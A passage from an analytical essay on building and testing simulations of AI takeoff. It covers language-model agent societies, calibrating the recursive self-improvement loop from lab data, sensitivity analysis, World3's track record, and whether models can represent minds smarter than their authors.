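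Modellers can add variety by hand. *TerraLingua* gives each agent a random personality, with traits for honesty and dominance, to offset the cooperative habits that companies train into their models. Antagonism was still rare. Mixing models from several companies, as *Emergence World* does, adds differences that don't have to be written into prompts, but the number of models limits how many kinds of agent there can be.

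The agents' language model was also trained on text about societies, including fictional ones. In one *TerraLingua* run, an artifact contained an order for all beings to report to a command hub. Manifestos for freedom appeared in response, and later the commands returned. The agents may have been responding to their circumstances, but they may also have been continuing a story of tyranny and revolt that appeared many times in their model's training data. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes a related problem called stereotype completion, in which an agent fills the gaps in its role with a familiar but inaccurate idea of how such a person acts.

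Hand-written rules also carry their author's beliefs about society, but a reader can find those beliefs in the code. With language-model agents, a modeller has to look for such beliefs by experiment. For instance, the modeller can keep all the incentives the same but replace words like "command" and "town hall" with terms that suggest no story. If the revolt still happens, the agents' circumstances are a better explanation than the wording.

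### Wording, order and the rules of the world

Li and Tao argue more broadly that modellers reward agents for sounding right, when a simulation needs them to decide as real people would. An agent can speak convincingly as a voter and still react wrongly when taxes change. Its decisions may also depend on things that should not matter, such as how the modeller phrased the role, how much of the agent's memory the program cuts off, or who acts first. Li and Tao add that many results come from the environment, meaning what agents can see, afford and get away with, rather than from their conversations.

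Their paper argues from earlier work and reports no new experiment, but the 2026 simulations support parts of it. Colonies lasted 1,671 steps or 108, depending on the guidance in the prompt. An agent should behave differently when its goal changes from its own energy to the group's, but not when the modeller expresses the same goal in other words. The comparisons in *TerraLingua* and *The Energy Society* changed the content of the instructions, not just the phrasing. A modeller can test the effect of phrasing alone by writing ten versions of the prompt with the same meaning and treating the spread of results as part of the error.

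Li and Tao also criticise the habit of presenting a few striking transcripts without showing how much runs vary. This is tempting because language models are expensive to run. A full *TerraLingua* run with 20 living agents takes 60,000 calls to the model. Running it 2,000 times with random parameters would take 120 million calls, whereas doing so was easy with the equations for the economy with weak demand.

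In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object that most simulations give agents set tasks in a fixed world, which they think rules out the invention and upheaval that real societies go through. They want agents and environments to change each other without a fixed end point, and they regard unpredictability as a strength. They base this on a review of existing systems, most of which they find too limited.

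The newer simulations partly meet this demand. Agents in *TerraLingua* could read and build on one another's artifacts, and each agent wrote about 40 per cent fewer when the program prevented this. In one run, notes about first meetings led to a protocol for sharing energy and then to a detailed plan. Another language model judged which artifacts descended from which, so the evidence for such sequences is weaker than the evidence for the drop in output. In *Emergence World*, however, agents were free to invent tools but rarely did, so an open environment does not guarantee change.

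The two position papers also conflict. Li and Tao want a modeller to be able to say which assumption caused a result, and every freedom that Chen and colleagues would add makes that harder. I don't expect a single takeoff model to achieve both aims.

A modeller can get round this by using an open-ended run to find behaviour worth studying, then writing that behaviour into a simpler model as a rule.

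### Standing in for people and standing in for AI

Li and Tao limit their argument to agents that stand in for humans. A takeoff simulation also has AI inhabitants, and a language model is a much better choice for these because it doesn't have to imitate a different kind of mind. The agents in *Emergence World* have prompts that describe them as AI agents, so the towns are more a test of real AI systems in an artificial place than a simulation of AI.

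Several criticisms of using language models as inhabitants are much weaker when the inhabitants represent AI agents. If a company deploys thousands of copies of one model, those copies really will be similar, and the simulation should reflect that. It should also include the habits a model picked up from its training data and its sensitivity to wording, since real AI agents work from prompts too. Hand-written rules would leave all of this out unless the modeller thought of it.

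The exception covers only the particular models in the simulation, in roles like those they would have in reality. A result about Grok 4.1 Fast in a town that rewards intimidation is not a result about AI in general, and how well a present model can stand in for a far more capable one is a separate problem. The exception also doesn't cover the company race, because a company consists of managers, investors and employees, and the fact that Anthropic trained Claude doesn't make Claude a better model of Anthropic's board.

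This suggests a mixed population for a takeoff model. Hand-written rules suit households and voters, whose behaviour a modeller can compare with data, and everything physical, such as how fast capability grows and how many chips exist. Language models suit the AI systems, and perhaps negotiations in which a fixed list of moves would leave out the interesting ones. The growth rule can then set how many copies of an AI agent run and how many actions each takes per turn, while the language model generates those actions. The modeller can rerun the simulation with only the agents or only the growth changed, to see which produced the result.

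## Setting the parameters from data

A growth rule needs parameter values before it can produce dates. Calibration means setting those values from measurements, which is possible for only some of a takeoff model's parameters.

| Parameter | What modellers can base it on |
|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training efficiency | several estimates, from 1.5-fold to tenfold |
| Yearly growth in research inputs | counts of staff and chips, but not how laboratories divide their spending |
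| How much efficiency raises capability | benchmark scores and training compute of many models |
| How much capability speeds up research | staff surveys, counts of code and one outside review |
| How far software can still improve | informed guesses |

Burtsev's feedback strengths belong with the guesses, since Burtsev picked them as illustrations.

### Three links in a loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors treat self-improvement as a chain of links. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link can hold back the whole loop. Acceleration sustains itself if:

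return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The product is a reproduction number, like Burtsev's. Efficiency here means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability.

The first term is the percentage rise in efficiency from a one per cent increase in research effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty. When growth is steady, this equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort in Jones's growth rule. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the term is 1.

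For the third term, they assume that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the index, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.

The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much. The size of a point doesn't affect the test, because if Epoch AI halved it, the 6.5 would double and the 15 per cent would halve.

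Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product about 0.6, too low for the loop to sustain itself.

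The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the return may also have risen recently, which would not be visible in the average. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, the return on those points would be twice the average and above the threshold. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note.

### How far the threshold moves

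The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on two growth rates that nobody knows well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, not threefold. The illustrative rows below change one growth rate at a time and keep the 6.5 fixed.

| Efficiency grows each year | Research inputs grow each year | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
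|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7.3% |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 42% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 25% |

The estimate of 9 per cent falls just short if efficiency grows sixfold, but is enough if it grows tenfold. The tenfold and 1.5-fold rates both come from published estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues, but the tenfold rate covers all of AI development, while the 1.5-fold rate covers only small-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

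Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If running these models accounted for 2 per cent of research spending (an invented figure) and kept growing at that pace, the threshold would rise from 15 to about 18 per cent.

Outsiders can't observe efficiency directly, so they estimate how much capability has risen, remove the part explained by extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Suppose a new model performs as if it had 15 times as much compute as last year's. If outsiders think the developer used five times as much, they infer a threefold gain in efficiency. But if the developer actually used only 2.5 times as much, the gain was sixfold.

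This kind of error seems to be common. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that recent growth in capability has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If outsiders have overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has grown faster than they think and the threshold is lower.

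The threefold figure also covers only pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Similarly, thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A modeller who measured only pretraining would have missed most of the progress.

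The assumption of steady growth causes another error. If efficiency growth is speeding up, research effort is rising faster than the difficulty can offset, so the true return to research is higher than the ratio of growth rates, and the true threshold is lower.

Estimates from past data can also err in the opposite direction, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Past gains from such methods depended on growing compute, so they may not continue in a simulation that holds compute fixed. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little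 in that time.

### What a better model does for research

Most estimates of the middle term rely on what staff say about their own work. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in May and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In an earlier METR study, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. By October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated their productivity gain at about 12-fold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence.

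Counting merged code gives an estimate of the productivity gain that doesn't rely on self-reports. Kwa (2026), which gives a METR researcher's personal view, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half is no more productive than before, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83. This factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

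The figure depends more on how valuable the code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, it falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

A more productive researcher still has to wait for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate that the overall pace of research rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed, so a 2.83-fold gain in speed becomes a 1.77-fold gain in the pace of research. If that gain came over the same 16 points of capability, each point would add only 3.6 per cent, less than half of the 9 per cent. The periods match only roughly, but the comparison shows that a modeller who enters the productivity of a person instead of a laboratory can get a much larger effect.

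The middle term can also be estimated from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money where it helps most, the term equals γ (gamma) times the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. Gamma measures how much one point of capability is worth compared with running more copies, and estimates from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. If gamma is 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running models to reach the threshold, and if it is 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. Laboratories don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. This method therefore suggests a much weaker loop than the staff survey does, unless the estimates of gamma are out of date or laboratories spend too little on running models.

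### Whether progress is already speeding up

A modeller can also look for acceleration in the results without measuring the links. Langley tested six measures of AI performance for accelerating growth and found it in none of them.

Scores on a benchmark with a maximum level off near the top even if ability is accelerating. Suppose an AI system's odds of solving a task start at 1 to 9, then grow fourfold, sixfold, eightfold and tenfold in successive years. Its score rises from 10 per cent to 31, 73, 96 and 99.5 per cent. The yearly gain peaks at 42 percentage points in the second year and falls to 4 by the fourth.

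Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) mostly avoids this problem by using scales without a maximum. Some of these scales estimate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions it answers. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth, based on unusual coding tasks with only five attempts each, showed none. However, it included only about a year of data from before the change.

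The best of the three descriptions was a pair of straight lines, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A switch to a better training method explains this at least as well as a feedback loop does. A modeller who drew one smooth curve through both periods could mistake the switch for a returns exponent above 1. Another obstacle is that capability has no agreed unit, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026).

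The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considered this estimate very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.

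A loop can double the pace of progress without passing the threshold. If staff and chips keep growing steadily and the loop returns half of every gain (a strength of 0.5), each gain eventually adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 times its original size, so the growth rate doubles in the long run. The threshold determines whether progress keeps accelerating once staff and chips stop growing.

### Drawing the parameters at random

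Forethought's model begins when AI takes over all AI research, and compute stays constant from then on. The program draws a value for each parameter from a range, runs the model, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | small surveys of researchers and a simple growth model |
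| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | data on computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in tenfold gains | 6 | 11 | 16 | comparisons with how efficiently humans learn |

It also draws a fourth, less important parameter for the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

In about 60 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years did. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at recent rates, with about half coming from better software and half from more compute. The model holds compute fixed, so software has to make six years of its own usual progress to produce three years of overall AI progress.

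The estimate of r, the ratio that determines whether progress speeds up, shows how little these parameters rely on measurement. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Forethought doubles that figure because efficiency gains also make models more capable, and raises it to 4 to account for improvements after pretraining. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software nears its limits. Without the first adjustment, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down from the start.

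The choice of range also determines the chance that progress initially accelerates, which happens when the value drawn is above 1. Forethought spreads its draws evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which makes the chance 58 per cent. A range from 0.3 to 2.7, equally wide on that scale, would make it 45 per cent. The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate, and Forethought calls it a massive remaining uncertainty. It advises readers to take at most one significant figure of its results seriously.

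The initial speed-up may already need adjusting. Forethought warns that AI systems that automate only part of the research will find some of the easy improvements first, leaving less for full automation to add. If METR is right about Anthropic, these systems are already doing so. A modeller who starts a run in 2026 should introduce the speed-up gradually, as one variant of Forethought's model does, rather than as an eightfold jump later.

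### What laboratories could publish

Some useful figures are already public. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work and took some part in more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). These shares describe how much work AI does, but not how much faster research would go with a better model. To estimate the elasticities, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for other data, including:

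- the training compute of models released since 2024;
- total research spending over time, and how much of it goes to staff, experiments, data and running AI models;
- efficiency gains measured at several scales of training;
- randomised trials in which some teams get a more capable model than others;
- how well AI systems working alone solve real training problems.

They also want experiments that randomly vary teams' staff and computing power, to show how far one can replace the other. That would be expensive, so they suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

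Simulations that include an economy need five more elasticities, such as how much capability raises output, but there is little evidence for estimating them. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. A laboratory's budget also depends more on what investors expect than on its current sales, so revenue figures alone aren't enough to estimate how capability affects spending on chips.

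Laboratories have a reason to withhold the most useful data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration could give others a road map for going faster. A laboratory could instead let an outside reviewer calculate the product of the three terms and publish only that number each quarter. Modellers could then see how close the loop was to the threshold without learning which methods had strengthened the loop.

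## Testing the model and tracing where its results come from

A program that produces a plausible curve may still contain a coding mistake, or an assumption that determines the result by itself. The order of the tests matters. For example, measuring how a result responds to its inputs is a waste of time while the code still has a bug.

### Write down what the program does

The usual format for describing an agent-based model is the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which ecologists introduced in 2006. According to Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, early descriptions often left out so much that nobody could rebuild the model. An ODD description has seven parts, always in the same order:

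1. the model's purpose, and the real-world patterns by which to judge it;
2. the entities in the model, the variables that describe them, and the scales of time and space;
3. what happens in each step, and in what order;
4. design concepts, such as what agents can sense and how they adapt;
5. the starting values;
6. any outside data the program reads during a run;
7. every process in full detail.

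The order in which a program updates developers is easy to forget and can change the result, even when the equations are the same. Suppose a leading developer has a capability of 10 and grows by 20 per cent a step, while a follower at 5 closes a tenth of the gap by copying. The follower gains 0.7 if the program updates the leader first, because the leader is then at 12, but 0.5 if the program updates the follower first.

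Grimm and colleagues find that many modellers describe the model they have in mind instead of the one they coded. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Neither the published Sugarscape code nor niplav's search model matches its description. Grimm and colleagues think the most important design concept is which processes the modeller imposed and which arise from the agents' own decisions. In Wossnig's economy, for example, the modeller imposed the automation schedule.

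### Check the code against known answers

A modeller can first test the program on a case solved by hand. In the earlier example with a returns exponent of 1.5, capability should reach 16 at year three, so a program that gives 8.5 has a time-step error. The modeller can also simulate two identical developers. They should stay level if there are no random shocks, and swapping their places in the program's list should not change the results. If the results do change, the program may be letting whichever developer is listed first buy chips before everyone else.

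Some quantities also have to balance. Wossnig's 142 tests included the model's two accounting identities, one for deposits and one for net worth, and both held to within the computer's rounding error. In a takeoff model, the chips that all developers hold should add up to the chips that exist.

In *BeforeIT.jl*, Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) describe software for simulating national economies with up to millions of agents, and test it at three levels. They run single functions, such as the central bank's rule for setting interest rates, on particular numbers and compare the results with answers worked out on paper. After every step of the simulation, they check that GDP equals total spending. Finally, they switch off the randomness and check that the whole program's results exactly match those of the older program it replaces. A server repeats the tests whenever someone changes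 the code.

A model should also give its original results when the modeller switches off an extension. For example, BeforeIT allows any number of banks, and setting the number to one restores the original model. Similarly, a takeoff model with an added political layer should give the same results as before when the political response is set to zero.

Correct code can still contain a bad assumption. In an earlier version of Wossnig's model, wealth that had fled abroad compounded without limit until nearly all taxable wealth was gone. Wossnig rejected that version because the result was not credible.

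### Repeat the run with new random seeds

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate all its random draws, so the same seed always produces the same run. To find out how much of a result is luck, the modeller changes only the seed and runs the program again.

In niplav's search model, 9 of 14 runs contained late jumps. Even if all 14 had used the same settings, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 39 to 84 per cent. If 64 of 100 runs had contained late jumps, the interval would be 54 to 73 per cent. Halving the interval takes about four times as many runs, and rare outcomes need even more. If a catastrophe happens in 1 per cent of runs, there is an 87 per cent chance that 14 runs would include none. Even a hundred runs without one would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

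The number of runs needed depends on the result being measured. Wossnig used 10 to 12 seeds, which may be enough to measure inequality across 2,000 households, because their individual luck largely cancels out. But a race has only one winner per run, so estimating a developer's chance of winning can take more runs. A developer with a true 70 per cent chance would win five or fewer of ten runs about 15 per cent of the time.

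Using the same random seeds for two settings, such as a society with and without a new law, helps when comparing them because chance then affects both equally. Each process in the model needs its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise, one extra draw for the law shifts every later draw, and the same events no longer get the same random numbers in both runs.

### Switch self-improvement off

A takeoff model needs two comparison runs, one of which keeps AI as it is on the first day. Wossnig held automation fixed in the same way and found that the economy settled at the same ratio of capital to output from any starting point. If unemployment in a simulated society rises for twenty years while AI is held fixed, something other than AI is causing the rise.

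In the comparison run, AI keeps improving through human research and other outside inputs, but its improvements no longer speed up research. The modeller should hold AI's contribution to research at its starting level instead of removing it. Removing it would make research in this run slower than it is today, and the estimated effect of the feedback loop would then include work that AI already does.

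Without its search, niplav's AI would have only background growth, which multiplies intelligence by about 7.7 over a whole run. The search must therefore have caused the jump that made one AI 16 times more intelligent in a single step.

### Vary the numbers

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. It can quickly show that a result depends heavily on a guess. *How War Distorts International Trade* (2026) describes a simulation in which a war disrupts trade within a certain radius. One parameter hardly mattered and another only scaled the result, but a small change in the radius had a disproportionate effect. Because the radius was a guess, the study turned to a statistical model fitted to trade data. Wossnig found a similar problem with the share of displaced work that becomes unemployment instead of lower wages. This parameter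 had the least evidence behind it, and raising it from 10 to 50 per cent changed the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points.

Testing very small parameter changes is less informative in an agent-based model. Meligrana and colleagues slightly changed 17 parameters in a simulation of Austria's economy to see which changes would raise GDP. With a suitably small change, this worked over one quarter, but over four quarters the results became erratic. Firms hire whole workers and buyers meet sellers at random, so a tiny change can determine whether a firm hires one more worker, which can alter the rest of the run. In a takeoff model, a similarly small change could affect which developer gets ahead.

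*8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) warns that varying one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. Suppose the strength of an improvement loop is the product of two links, each estimated at 0.8 but possibly as high as 1.2, and the loop sustains itself only if its strength is above 1. Raising either link alone to 1.2 gives a strength of only 0.96, but raising both gives 1.44, which is enough to sustain the loop.

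Sobol analysis finds such interactions by drawing all the inputs at random together. It divides the variance of the result (the average squared distance from the mean) among the inputs, and gives each input two numbers:

- The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller knew this input exactly.
- The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the modeller knew every other input exactly. It includes interactions.

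Suppose the result is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 2. The result is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Each input has a first-order index of one third and a total index of two thirds. The first-order indices add up to two thirds, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the inputs.

Wossnig varied eight inputs in about 1,150 runs of the economy with a wealth tax. These are the total indices for inequality of wealth:

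| Input | Total index |
|---|---|
| How much returns on wealth differ between households | 0.61 |
| How long those differences persist | 0.24 |
| How quickly new households replace old ones | 0.11 |
| How much people spend out of their wealth | 0.07 |
| Tax avoidance, and wealth moving abroad | 0.05 to 0.06 each |

The last row is uncertain, since a second analysis of the same size gave values nearer 0.13. Some first-order estimates were also slightly negative, which is impossible for a true share of variance. Wossnig calls the two tax responses an order of magnitude less important than the differences in returns, but in the second analysis the gap is only about fivefold. The result for government finances was much clearer, with nearly all the variation coming from the ease with which capital can replace labour.

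These shares depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If a result is the sum of two inputs with equally wide ranges, each accounts for half the variance. Doubling the width of one range raises its share to 80 per cent, although nothing in the model has changed. If the modeller mistakenly makes an input's range too narrow, that input will therefore look less important than it is.

Drawing every parameter at random can also produce impossible combinations, as the ecology guide points out. A takeoff modeller can discard draws that fail to reproduce the past few years of AI progress. With singular growth, a single run that reaches infinity makes the variance meaningless, so the modeller can instead analyse whether capability passes a certain level by a certain date.

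Testing a model under different settings may take a lot of computing even without language models. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) tested a version of Sugarscape at only 40 combinations of settings, and still found that generating the data was computationally demanding. The tests were worth running because the best policy changed with conditions such as the pollution rate, which a modeller might know only roughly.

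### Change the structure

Sobol analysis varies the inputs to a fixed set of equations, so no number of runs could have shown how far foreign ownership in Wossnig's model economy depends on leaving out trade in goods.

In BeforeIT, a modeller can replace one rule while keeping the markets, accounts and the rest of the economy the same, so any difference in the results comes from the new rule. One variant changes how firms set prices, and another has people forecast growth rates instead of levels of output.

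A takeoff modeller could do the same with the growth rule, keeping the developers, chips and government fixed and running the model under the power rule, then under A log A, and then with a minimum generation time of three months. If the government has time to react in two versions but not in the third, the result depends on the growth rule and is only weak evidence about governments. In a search model, the modeller could change the distribution from which the program draws new designs.

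Having a second team rebuild the model from its written description is a stronger test than having them rerun the original code, which would reproduce its bugs. If the two programs give different results, either one of them contains a mistake or the description leaves something out. If they agree, the evidence is stronger when the second team has also chosen its own simplifications, because models that share equations also share any errors in them.

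### What can be compared with reality

There are no past takeoffs to compare a model with. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) adds that waiting may not show whether a model is right either, because a projection can change what people do. If a simulation persuades governments to slow AI down and no takeoff follows, nobody will know whether its projection was right.

The parts of a model are easier to check than the whole. A modeller can compare the copying rate with how quickly real developers catch up, or a rule for cutting corners with what people do in experiments. Grimm and colleagues suggest testing each major part separately under all the conditions it will meet in the full model. In a takeoff model, such tests are possible only up to present levels of capability, and the most interesting part of the run comes later.

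Modellers can also check whether a model reproduces known patterns. In Wossnig's economy without a government, the richest 1 per cent of households hold about 24 per cent of the wealth and the richest tenth about 53 per cent, similar to the shares in advanced economies. This is reassuring but weak evidence for the model, because many mechanisms make wealth unequal, including the much simpler ones in Sugarscape. Matching several unrelated patterns at once is harder and so would be stronger evidence, especially if the modeller had listed them beforehand in the first part of the ODD description.

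### Fifty years of World3

The closest precedent for a takeoff model is World3, the system-dynamics model behind *Limits to Growth*. It uses a few feedback loops to simulate the whole world from 1900 to 2100, projecting decades ahead and past a turning point beyond the range of the data. In the standard run, resources become scarce and industry, food production and population collapse in the twenty-first century. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, explains that doubling the resources still leads to collapse, because higher industrial output then causes runaway pollution.

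The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that none of the model's relationships came from data. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, replies that the modelers used historical data to set numerical values but did not fit the model statistically. Other critics showed that small parameter changes could greatly alter a scenario. When the physicist Graham Turner repeated those changes, the paths changed, but growth still ended in overshoot and collapse.

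That answers the complaint about sensitivity, but *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the design of the scenarios makes every path based on continued growth end in collapse, whether the economy is capitalist or socialist. If so, a collapse that occurs whatever numbers are used is evidence only about the model's equations. A takeoff model in which one developer always wins may have the same problem.

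The book never predicted that resources would run out by 1990, but some critics attacked it as if it had, and a United Nations agency was still repeating the claim in 2002. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) pointed out that the scenarios also did not show collapse by the end of the twentieth century, and found that the data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run best.

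Branderhorst repeated the comparison using a later version of World3, ten variables and the data available in 2019. All four scenarios fitted closely. One of the two best fits assumes doubled resources and ends in a sharp decline. The other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a moderate decline. The data could not show which of these two was more accurate, because they diverge mainly after 2020. Since four scenarios with different futures all fitted closely, the fit is little evidence for any one of them, though Branderhorst regards it as a tribute to World3's accuracy.

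Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used an algorithm to adjust up to 35 parameters to match eight sets of data. The combined error fell by 18 per cent compared with the standard run, and the model still showed a collapse, between 2024 and 2030. However, the fit became worse for food, resources and human welfare, and some of the new values are hard to believe. Labour-force participation rose to 102 per cent, and the delay before persistent pollution takes effect grew from 20 to 116 years. The algorithm also produced different sets of parameters when it started from different values. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and consider the model's relationships valid only while the curves are rising.

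A takeoff modeller can learn from this record by working out when competing versions of a model start to give different predictions. If the fast and slow versions follow the same path until late 2028, a good fit to data from 2026 supports both equally. Modellers would also be wise to publish in advance which results, by which dates, would count against the model.

### An economy tested on its forecasts

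Economists have a much better chance to test their models, because new data arrive every quarter. For each quarter from 2010 to 2019, BeforeIT can set up a country's economy as it was at the time, simulate up to three years ahead and compare the forecast with what happened. It also forecasts with an autoregression, a simple formula that predicts a series from its own past values.

Meligrana and colleagues report results one year ahead for the variant with growth rates, across many EU countries. The agent-based model forecast investment clearly better than the simple formula in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the formula was often at least as good for GDP and inflation. The model forecast consumption in Estonia poorly, which the team attributes to large structural changes that no fixed set of rules captures easily. A takeoff would be a far larger structural change.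 Axtell and Farmer still list forecasting among the open challenges for agent-based models.

Takeoff modellers could easily use the same method. They could start the program at each quarter since 2023, using only the data available then, and forecast benchmark scores six and twelve months ahead. They could then compare these forecasts with a straight line extended from the recent scores. If the model is less accurate than the line, its extra detail is no reason to trust it. A more accurate model would have passed a test on the years before takeoff, as World3 did on the years before its scenarios diverged.

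### Warning signs

Readers who cannot run a model themselves can still look for four common faults:

- **A hidden cap.** Ask whether the result changes when the limit on capability does, like the winner's lead in Langley's model.
- **A threshold placed by hand.** Ask what happens if the threshold moves. If Burtsev had placed ASI at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the wait for it without feedback from AI would be 216 years instead of 96.
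- **A single run.** Ask how many seeds the modeller used and how much the results varied, particularly if the paper tells a vivid story about one simulated society.
- **A conclusion equal to an assumption.** Put the conclusion into one sentence and look for it in the equations. The shared ceiling in Burtsev's network is an example.

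## Whether a model can represent minds cleverer than its author

Every test so far compares the program with something its author already understands. In a takeoff model, though, one of the actors eventually becomes far cleverer than the author, which raises an objection to the whole exercise. A modeller who could write down what such an agent would do would be just as clever as the agent. Modellers instead write a fixed list of actions, such as buying chips or cutting corners on safety. The simulation therefore leaves out the strategies that only a cleverer mind would think of, and those might matter most in a real takeoff.

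### The story nobody could write

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge once attempted something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" (quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*). In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the point from stories to forecasts. He wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that people would have to discard their old models once machines became more intelligent than they were.

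The claim later became milder. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, argued only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and the economist Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, mostly accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". If progress becomes less understandable rather than unknowable, a model may still capture parts of it.

According to *Vinge law*, Vinge advised novelists to keep superhuman characters out of sight. Most takeoff models do the same, showing an AI's capability rise from, say, 10 to 1,000 but not what the AI does with it.

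### Knowing the program without knowing its moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the objection more exactly. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Its example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves.

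Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its chess moves, but they knew how it chose them. A reader of the Arbital article points out that anyone with enough time could work through its calculations on paper. So a modeller doesn't have to be as clever as the agent being modelled. The modeller can put a search program into a simulated society and let it find strategies the modeller never thought of.

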